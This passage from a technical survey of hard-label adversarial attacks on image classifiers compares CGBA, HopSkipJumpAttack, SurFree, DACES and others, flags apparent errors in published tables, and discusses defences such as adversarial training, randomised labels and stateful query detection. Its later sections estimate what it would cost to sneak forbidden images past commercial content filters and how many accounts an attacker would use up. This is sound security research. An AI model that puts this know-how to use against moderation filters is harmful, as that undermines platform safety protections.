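Mahmood and Rathbun proposed that two success rates are comparable only if both papers define success by the same conditions, with the same limits. The possible conditions are a wrong label, a limit on queries, and a limit on perturbation size. The seven hard-label attacks in the survey use five different combinations of these conditions, and only QEBA and SurFree require all three.

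Even these two do not pass the full test. Mahmood and Rathbun call SurFree the most query-efficient targeted l2 attack under the strictest conditions, because it succeeded on 90% of images within 500 queries. But SurFree is an untargeted attack, and its 90% rate is for an l2 perturbation limit of 30, while QEBA's rates are for targeted attacks with a limit of 12.3 or less. The survey helps identify unfair comparisons, but it provides no fair replacements because it compiles published results without rerunning the attacks.

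### How much of CGBA's lead comes from its subspace

In the main CGBA test, most attacks ran with the default settings from their own papers. HopSkipJumpAttack and Tangent Attack sampled directions from the full 150,528-dimensional image space, while SurFree used a subspace of 37,632 dimensions, CGBA one of 9,408 and GeoDA one of about 5,600. CGBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack therefore reflects both a better search method and a search space with one-sixteenth as many dimensions.

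QEBA would have been the natural control, because it adds a subspace to HopSkipJumpAttack and leaves the rest of the attack almost unchanged. Reza and colleagues discuss it but do not use it as a baseline. They tested how the subspace affects CGBA and SurFree on 100 images. A reduction factor of f keeps 1/f of the frequencies along each axis. The figures are median l2 perturbation sizes.

| Reduction factor | Directions left | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 queries | SurFree, 10,000 queries | CGBA, 10,000 queries |
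|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 84,672 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| 12 | about 1,000 | 10.42 | 4.81 | 1.71 | 1.41 |

At 1,000 queries, CGBA needed a small subspace to beat SurFree. Its perturbation was 17% larger than SurFree's with the mildest reduction, but about half as large with a factor of 8. At 10,000 queries, CGBA led at every factor, but it did worse with the smallest subspace, a factor of 12, than with a factor of 4/3. QEBA's theory predicts this, because a smaller subspace leaves out more of the normal vector.

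SurFree's results hardly depend on the factor, probably because SurFree already scales each frequency by its strength in the source image. Photographs contain much less fine texture than gradual shading, so the high frequencies contributed little even before the attacker removed them.

Judging by the ablation, the subspace explains most of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack at 1,000 queries but less than half of it at 10,000. This estimate assumes that the effect of the subspace multiplies with the effect of everything else in CGBA, including the arc search. At 1,000 queries in the main test, HopSkipJumpAttack's median was 2.2 times CGBA's. In the ablation, CGBA's median was 2.0 times as large with a subspace factor of 4/3 as with the usual 4, which leaves a ratio of only 1.1 for the rest of the method. At 10,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack's median was 2.9 times CGBA's, and the subspace accounts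 for a ratio of 1.4, which leaves 2.1 for the rest.

This estimate combines tests on different images. It also probably understates the effect of the subspace, because even a factor of 4/3 removes 44% of the directions.

The December 2025 paper that introduced ARS-OPT compared QEBA with CGBA-H in untargeted attacks. On Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer, CGBA-H was slightly ahead after 2,000 queries and slightly behind after 10,000. CGBA-H's untargeted medians in the CGBA paper are close to CGBA's, so these results cast doubt on whether CGBA would lead QEBA by much. But the results are inconclusive because they are means on other networks and do not include CGBA itself.

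### CIFAR-10, where every attack searched the full space

For CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues ran all attacks without a subspace, which removes the largest confounding factor. They used a PreActResNet-18 and a 40-layer wide residual network (WRN-40). The table gives median l2 perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images.

| Attack | PreActResNet-18, 1,000 queries | PreActResNet-18, 20,000 queries | WRN-40, 1,000 queries | WRN-40, 20,000 queries |
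|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.531 | 0.140 | 0.739 | 0.123 |
| Tangent Attack | 0.502 | 0.144 | 0.714 | 0.125 |
| GeoDA | 2.41 | 1.116 | 3.241 | 1.162 |
| Triangle Attack | 0.621 | 0.406 | 0.949 | 0.501 |
| SurFree | 0.428 | 0.140 | 0.493 | 0.119 |
| CGBA | 0.409 | 0.135 | 0.498 | 0.115 |

On the PreActResNet-18, CGBA's median perturbation was 23% smaller than HopSkipJumpAttack's after 1,000 queries but only 4% smaller after 20,000. The final medians, 0.135 for CGBA and 0.140 for HopSkipJumpAttack, correspond to typical changes of 0.62 and 0.64 brightness steps per pixel value, a difference of no practical importance. CGBA reached 0.140 sooner, after 15,000 queries. On WRN-40, its lead fell from 33% to 7%.

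These results support a narrower claim than the ImageNet table does. CGBA converges faster than HopSkipJumpAttack in the same space, but the two end with almost the same perturbation. Both may be close to the shortest possible perturbation on these small images, which would leave little room for improvement. On ImageNet, HopSkipJumpAttack was still improving after 20,000 queries, so a better search could have a larger effect.

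GeoDA's final median on the PreActResNet-18 was eight times CGBA's, which needs a separate explanation. With 20,000 queries, GeoDA's last batch has nearly 5,900 samples. On a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, that many samples would give an alignment of 0.74 and a perturbation only 1.35 times the minimum. The boundary may be too curved for GeoDA's straight-line search, or the attack may have run with settings that suit only ImageNet.

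### Apparent errors in the CGBA tables

The ResNet-101 results are further evidence that GeoDA's published area under the curve on ResNet-50, 129,362, is an error. GeoDA's medians are nearly the same on both networks at every budget, yet its area on ResNet-101 is 79,915. If GeoDA started equally well on both networks, its area on ResNet-50 should be about 78,000. That would move GeoDA from last to second among the five untargeted baselines on ResNet-50, behind SurFree.

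The CIFAR-10 table lists an untargeted median of 1.95 for CGBA-H on the PreActResNet-18 after 5,000 queries. The medians after 2,500 and 7,500 queries are 0.267 and 0.172, so the correct value is almost certainly 0.195. The published area for that run, 2,866, confirms this, because a median of 1.95 would push the area above 6,000.

In the subspace ablation, SurFree's results for a factor of 2 probably come from the main test on 1,000 images, although the ablation is supposed to use 100 randomly chosen images. SurFree's medians after 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 queries are 8.44, 4.42, 2.65 and 1.58 in both tests, while CGBA's medians at its usual factor differ between them. This weakens the paper's finding that SurFree works best with a factor of 2, but it hardly affects the conclusions about CGBA.

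### A shared codebase

A comparison by researchers who did not design any of the attacks avoids some of these problems. For BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues put 29 query-based attacks, both score-based and hard-label, into one codebase. They tested these and 30 transfer-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, covering 14,950 combinations of attack, network, dataset and setting. They name CISA the best hard-label attack.

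The codebase splits each query-based attack into four parts: choosing a starting point, querying, generating a perturbation and deciding whether to accept it. Researchers can replace one part and keep the others. For example, they could give SurFree and CGBA the same starting point and subspace and change only how the attacker chooses the search plane.

Zheng and colleagues also found that ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. A query count measured on one network is therefore weak evidence of the count on another, even for the same images.

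### DACES: a test of consistency and running time, 2026

In a 2026 workshop paper, Duwe, Münz and Hoos compared several attacks with their own, the Decision-based Attack via CMA-ES (DACES). CMA-ES is an evolutionary search method. DACES draws a population of perturbations, usually 23, from a Gaussian distribution and ranks them by l2 size, with a large penalty for any that leave the label correct. It then shifts the distribution towards the better half and repeats. To keep the computation manageable, it adjusts the variance of each coordinate separately and ignores correlations between coordinates.

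The distribution starts centred on the source, where every sample may have the correct label. The ranking would then give no information about where the boundary is, so the attacker quickly increases the spread until some samples are adversarial.

DACES also avoids querying the whole population in every generation. The attacker first queries only the sample closest to the source. If that sample gets the correct label, the attacker queries roughly the best quarter of the population, and if most of those also get the correct label, all 23 samples. This allows 80% more generations with the same number of queries.

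Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 untargeted queries on 200 images per dataset, using the original implementations and settings for the other attacks. They ran CGBA-H instead of CGBA because the latter "failed in most cases". The table gives the area under the curve for the four normally trained ImageNet networks and includes only the better of two DACES versions. The last row is the evolutionary attack Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019.

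| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 107,729 | 114,174 | 90,308 | 214,425 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 122,970 | 129,996 | 85,002 | 218,035 |
| CGBA-H | 377,780 | 435,364 | 78,872 | 103,177 |
| Triangle Attack | 191,133 | 203,052 | 161,763 | 380,992 |
| Evolutionary attack | 213,668 | 217,533 | 161,167 | 379,982 |

DACES had the smallest area on both ResNets and the smallest average over seven ImageNet networks, three of them adversarially trained. HopSkipJumpAttack, by then seven years old, came second. CGBA-H had the largest average, even though it was the best attack on VGG-16 and ViT. On the ResNets, Triangle Attack was ahead for about the first 3,000 queries, and DACES was ahead after that.

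Duwe and colleagues' results for CGBA-H on the ResNets are hard to reconcile with the CGBA paper. If the median in that paper had stayed constant from 20,000 to 30,000 queries, CGBA-H's area on ResNet-50 would be about 43,000, but they measured nine times as much. The same calculation for HopSkipJumpAttack gives areas only 12% to 18% below theirs on all four networks, so the images alone can't explain CGBA-H's result.

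The 2026 paper on latent geometric chords shows a similar pattern. CGBA's altered images were less similar to the source than HopSkipJumpAttack's on a ResNet-50, but CGBA did well on a vision transformer. PyTorch distributes more than one set of trained weights for both ResNets, so different weights could explain the results. Neither paper tests this, so the evidence for CGBA's lead on ResNet-50 still comes mainly from the original paper.

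Duwe and colleagues write that HopSkipJumpAttack performed best on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32×32 images in 100 classes. It had by far the smallest areas on the three convolutional networks, but its area on ViT was more than twice CGBA-H's. CGBA-H has the smallest published average area at 32,021, followed by HopSkipJumpAttack at 36,100 and DACES at 40,819. An average of raw areas depends heavily on the networks that are hardest to attack, so the ranking depends on which networks are included.

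The comparison also favours DACES in two ways. Duwe and colleagues tuned its settings with automated software but left the other attacks at their original settings. DACES searches a very small subspace on ImageNet. In one published example, it enlarges a 16×16 colour pattern to the full image, so it chooses 768 values, compared with 9,408 for CGBA-H.

Query count alone doesn't determine running time, because a GPU can evaluate many images at once if the attack allows it. DACES averaged 25.0 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 75.2 for CGBA-H, 126.0 for Triangle Attack and 300.5 for the evolutionary attack, which draws only one new image at a time. On CIFAR-100, DACES and CGBA-H were almost equal, at 23.6 and 23.8 seconds. HopSkipJumpAttack's code ran only on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds on ResNet-50, compared with 4,332 for DACES.

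These differences matter to someone testing their own network, but they would matter much less against an online service that limits requests, because the limit would slow every attack to the same rate.

Duwe and colleagues also measured what DACES adds to the existing attacks. For each ImageNet image, they took the smallest perturbation found by any attack. The average l2 norm of these perturbations was 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it, so DACES often succeeded where the others did poorly. CGBA-H's unusually weak results on the ResNets may explain some of this difference.

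## Query budgets against defended and deployed classifiers

Almost all published query counts come from attacks on undefended networks that answer every query and treat all queries alike. A company that deploys a classifier can train it to resist attacks, randomise its answers, watch for suspicious queries, or penalise users for some queries and not others. With any of these measures, the advantage of a more query-efficient attack may be larger or smaller than the published counts suggest.

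### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to label adversarial examples correctly, should move the decision boundary away from the images. In the flat-boundary example, if training moved the boundary from distance 1 to distance 3, no attack could succeed with a perturbation smaller than 3, however many queries it used.

The HopSkipJumpAttack paper tested its attack on defended MNIST networks in 2019, with an l∞ limit of 0.3, or 77 brightness steps per pixel. Against defensive distillation, which had already failed to stop the Boundary Attack, the attack succeeded on 86% of images within 1,000 queries and 99% within 50,000. Against adversarial training, it succeeded on only 11.0% within 50,000.

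A shortage of queries was probably not the reason, because HopSkipJumpAttack already did about as well as the white-box attacks with 1,000 queries. BIM, a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps, succeeded on only 7.4% of images. The experiment used MNIST because adversarial training works best there, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

The CGBA paper tests attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images for the untargeted test and 200 image pairs for the targeted one. In the untargeted test, CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the earlier attacks. The paper suggests that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary and that a flatter boundary suits a search guided by the normal vector. Paiton and colleagues later found this flattening on CIFAR-10. But a flatter boundary should also help the other attacks that estimate the normal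 vector, so it may not explain CGBA's lead over them. The test ranks attacks on a defended network and doesn't measure how much protection the defence still gives.

### Random labels

A classifier's label for the same image can vary because the service switches between models, or because the operator adds randomness as a defence. The operator can add noise to each input, crop it at random, or randomly switch off parts of the network (dropout).

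Binary search works poorly with misleading labels because each label permanently rules out half of the remaining interval. In the flat-boundary example, suppose the attacker searches the line at 60° to the normal vector, which crosses the boundary at distance 2, starting from an adversarial image at distance 6. The first query, at distance 3, should be adversarial. If the classifier returns the correct label instead, the attacker rules out everything closer than 3, and the search ends at that distance. Small samples around that point are all adversarial, so the attacker learns nothing about the normal vector. If 5% of labels are misleading, a search of 26 queries has a 74% chance of getting at least one.

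A sum over many samples is much more tolerant. If a share ε of the labels has the wrong sign, the average contribution along the normal vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the random scatter stays the same. It follows from the alignment formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that the attacker needs

1/(1 − 2ε)²

times as many samples for the same alignment. That is 23% more at an error rate of 5%, 56% more at 10% and a hundred times as many at 45%.

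To handle noisy labels, PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJumpAttack's binary search with a probabilistic one. The attacker keeps a probability for each possible position of the boundary, updates it after every label, and stops when further searching would use more queries than it saves in the next step. The attacker also estimates the noise level and draws enough samples for the estimated gradient to align with the true one as closely as HopSkipJumpAttack's would without noise.

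The table shows results on MNIST when the researchers replaced a fixed share of the labels with other labels chosen at random. Each figure is the median l2 perturbation size divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three queries | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
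| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Replacing one label in 20 made HopSkipJumpAttack's perturbations nearly four times as large. Querying each input three times and taking the majority label helped, but the attack still did worse than PopSkipJump and used more than twice as many queries.

Noise added to the input is harder for an attacker to handle than a fixed error rate, because the probability of each label changes gradually across the boundary. Very close to the boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely. Halving the length of the sampled perturbations in that region quadruples the number the attacker needs. This is why PopSkipJump needs longer perturbations than HopSkipJumpAttack.

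Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested PopSkipJump against dropout, input noise, random cropping and random choice among the classes, using 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. After 32 rounds, its perturbations were about as small as HopSkipJumpAttack's on the same networks without randomness. They conclude that these defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to hard-label attacks.

That conclusion assumes a fixed number of rounds, but the number of queries rises with the noise and may reach a million per image. The researchers also measured the distance to the point where the correct and adversarial labels are equally likely, and an attacker who wants an image that works every time needs a larger perturbation. Randomness can therefore stop an attacker with a small query budget, though not one who can make many more queries.

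### Watching for near-identical images

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a service keep a history of past queries and look for sequences that seem to be steps toward an adversarial example. In the simplest version, the service compares each new image with earlier ones from the same account and flags the account if too many are nearly the same.

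Attacks that estimate the normal vector are easy to detect with a monitor that looks for similar queries. CGBA's samples on ImageNet change a typical pixel value by about a hundredth of a brightness step, so the 30 images in its first batch are almost identical once pixel values are rounded. The monitor could detect this within the first hundred queries, so it would make little difference whether the full attack needed 2,000 queries or 20,000.

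Comparing every image with every other one is slow. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that checking one ImageNet-sized image against a million stored ones took 23 minutes on a server, and describes a faster method based on fingerprints:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and turn each window into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 hashes.
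3. Keep the 50 hashes with the highest values as the fingerprint. The same image always gives the same fingerprint.
4. Flag the image if more than a set number of its hashes, for example 25, match one earlier fingerprint.

According to the paper's formula, two unrelated images that share a tenth of their hashes would match, causing a false alarm, at most about once in ten trillion comparisons. If they share a quarter, the limit rises to about once in 26,000. A service with a million stored images makes a million comparisons per query, so each query could produce nearly 40 false matches if all the stored images were that similar to it.

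The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how similar honest users' images are. On ImageNet, consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs. Random pairs are an easy test, however, because real users upload the same photograph twice, or several frames of one video.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of monitors and note that designers usually pick the threshold by hand. *AdvQDet* (2024) continues this line of work, in which the service judges each new query by the most similar past one.

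A service with a high detection rate may still fail to stop attacks. *Blacklight* distinguishes the share of attacks detected before they succeed from the share of an attack's queries that are flagged. If the service bans an account after detecting an attack, the attacker can continue from another one, and a false alarm locks out an honest user. The paper therefore recommends rejecting each flagged query, which works only if the service flags nearly all of the attack's queries. If the service rejects 90% of them at random, an attack that needs 2,000 answers has to send 20,000 queries. At 99%, it has to send 200,000. A more efficient attack needs fewer answers, which offsets some of this increase.

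Adaptive attacks have defeated some detectors of this kind, so detection rates measured on unmodified attacks probably overstate the protection.

### When some labels cost more than others

The usual query count treats all labels alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for a service that filters out forbidden content. Uploading an innocent picture costs the attacker almost nothing, but a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden can lead to a suspended account. They call this a flagged query and write the attacker's cost as

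total queries × base cost + flagged queries × penalty.

The attacker starts from a forbidden image and wants the filter to accept it, so every query that returns the original label is flagged. The researchers counted these queries in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating each image's correct class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation size of 10 in l2 or 8/255 in l∞.

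| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| l2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| l2 | HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| l∞ | HopSkipJumpAttack | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| l∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of every attack's queries were flagged. We would expect this from binary searches and from samples that fall evenly on both sides of the boundary. The Boundary Attack's flagged share is higher because most of its proposals fail, and the classifier gives each failed proposal the original label.

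Counting only flagged queries leaves the order of these attacks unchanged, but redesigning the attacks to avoid flagged queries changes it. A redesigned OPT, the slowest l2 attack in the table, needed only 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack's 953, but it also needed about 1.7 million ordinary ones. By these medians, it beats HopSkipJumpAttack only if a flagged query counts for more than 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so redesigning OPT might or might not help. A redesigned RayS is a clearer improvement, with less than half as many flagged queries as the original and only about a fifth more queries in total.

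Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the redesigned l2 attacks ignore the number of ordinary queries. An account on X (formerly Twitter) can post only 2,400 times a day, so a million harmless posts would take more than a year. Their own versions of existing attacks account for both ordinary and flagged queries by testing more points on the adversarial side of the boundary and giving more weight to the few flagged labels they receive.

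The researchers compared attacks on 500 ImageNet images, using several penalties for flagged queries. These are the median l2 perturbation sizes on two networks when each flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones toward a total budget of 250,000.

| Attack | Original version | Cost-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 9.97 and 9.67 | 6.23 and 5.61 |
| GeoDA | 10.80 and 9.83 | 5.78 and 4.35 |
| SurFree | 17.49 and 16.12 | 7.59 and 6.35 |
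| HopSkipJumpAttack | 23.72 and 22.46 | 12.28 and 10.74 |

Among the original versions, CGBA had the smallest perturbations at every penalty, though GeoDA's were nearly as small at the highest one. Among the versions that account for the penalty, GeoDA overtook CGBA. HopSkipJumpAttack ranked second on one network when a flagged query counted as two ordinary ones, and last when it counted as 1,000.

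This is mostly because a large penalty for flagged queries leaves the attacker with few queries. If half the queries are flagged, a budget of 250,000 allows only about 500. For services with severe penalties, the rankings at small query budgets therefore matter most and the results at 20,000 queries matter least.

Even 500 queries may be too many. Salmani and colleagues estimate that if X suspends an account after ten violations and flags half of an attacker's queries, the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts. A 500-query attack would then use up about 25 accounts. The actual limits are uncertain because both papers had to infer them from published policies.

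Debenedetti and colleagues also ran both versions of RayS on 200 images against a commercial filter for sexual content. The original needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median l∞ perturbation of about 32 brightness steps, and the redesigned version needed 79. These query counts are low, but the perturbations were visible and four times the size used in the ImageNet comparison. The researchers think the perturbations were probably this large because the service accepts only whole brightness steps, so the attack cannot measure small improvements. This would also be a serious problem for CGBA, because its final perturbations on ResNet-50 typically change a pixel value by less than one step.

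The filter charged the same for every query and did not penalise flagged ones. The test therefore shows that an attack can work on a commercial classifier with a few hundred queries, but it does not show that the attack would work on a platform that suspends accounts.
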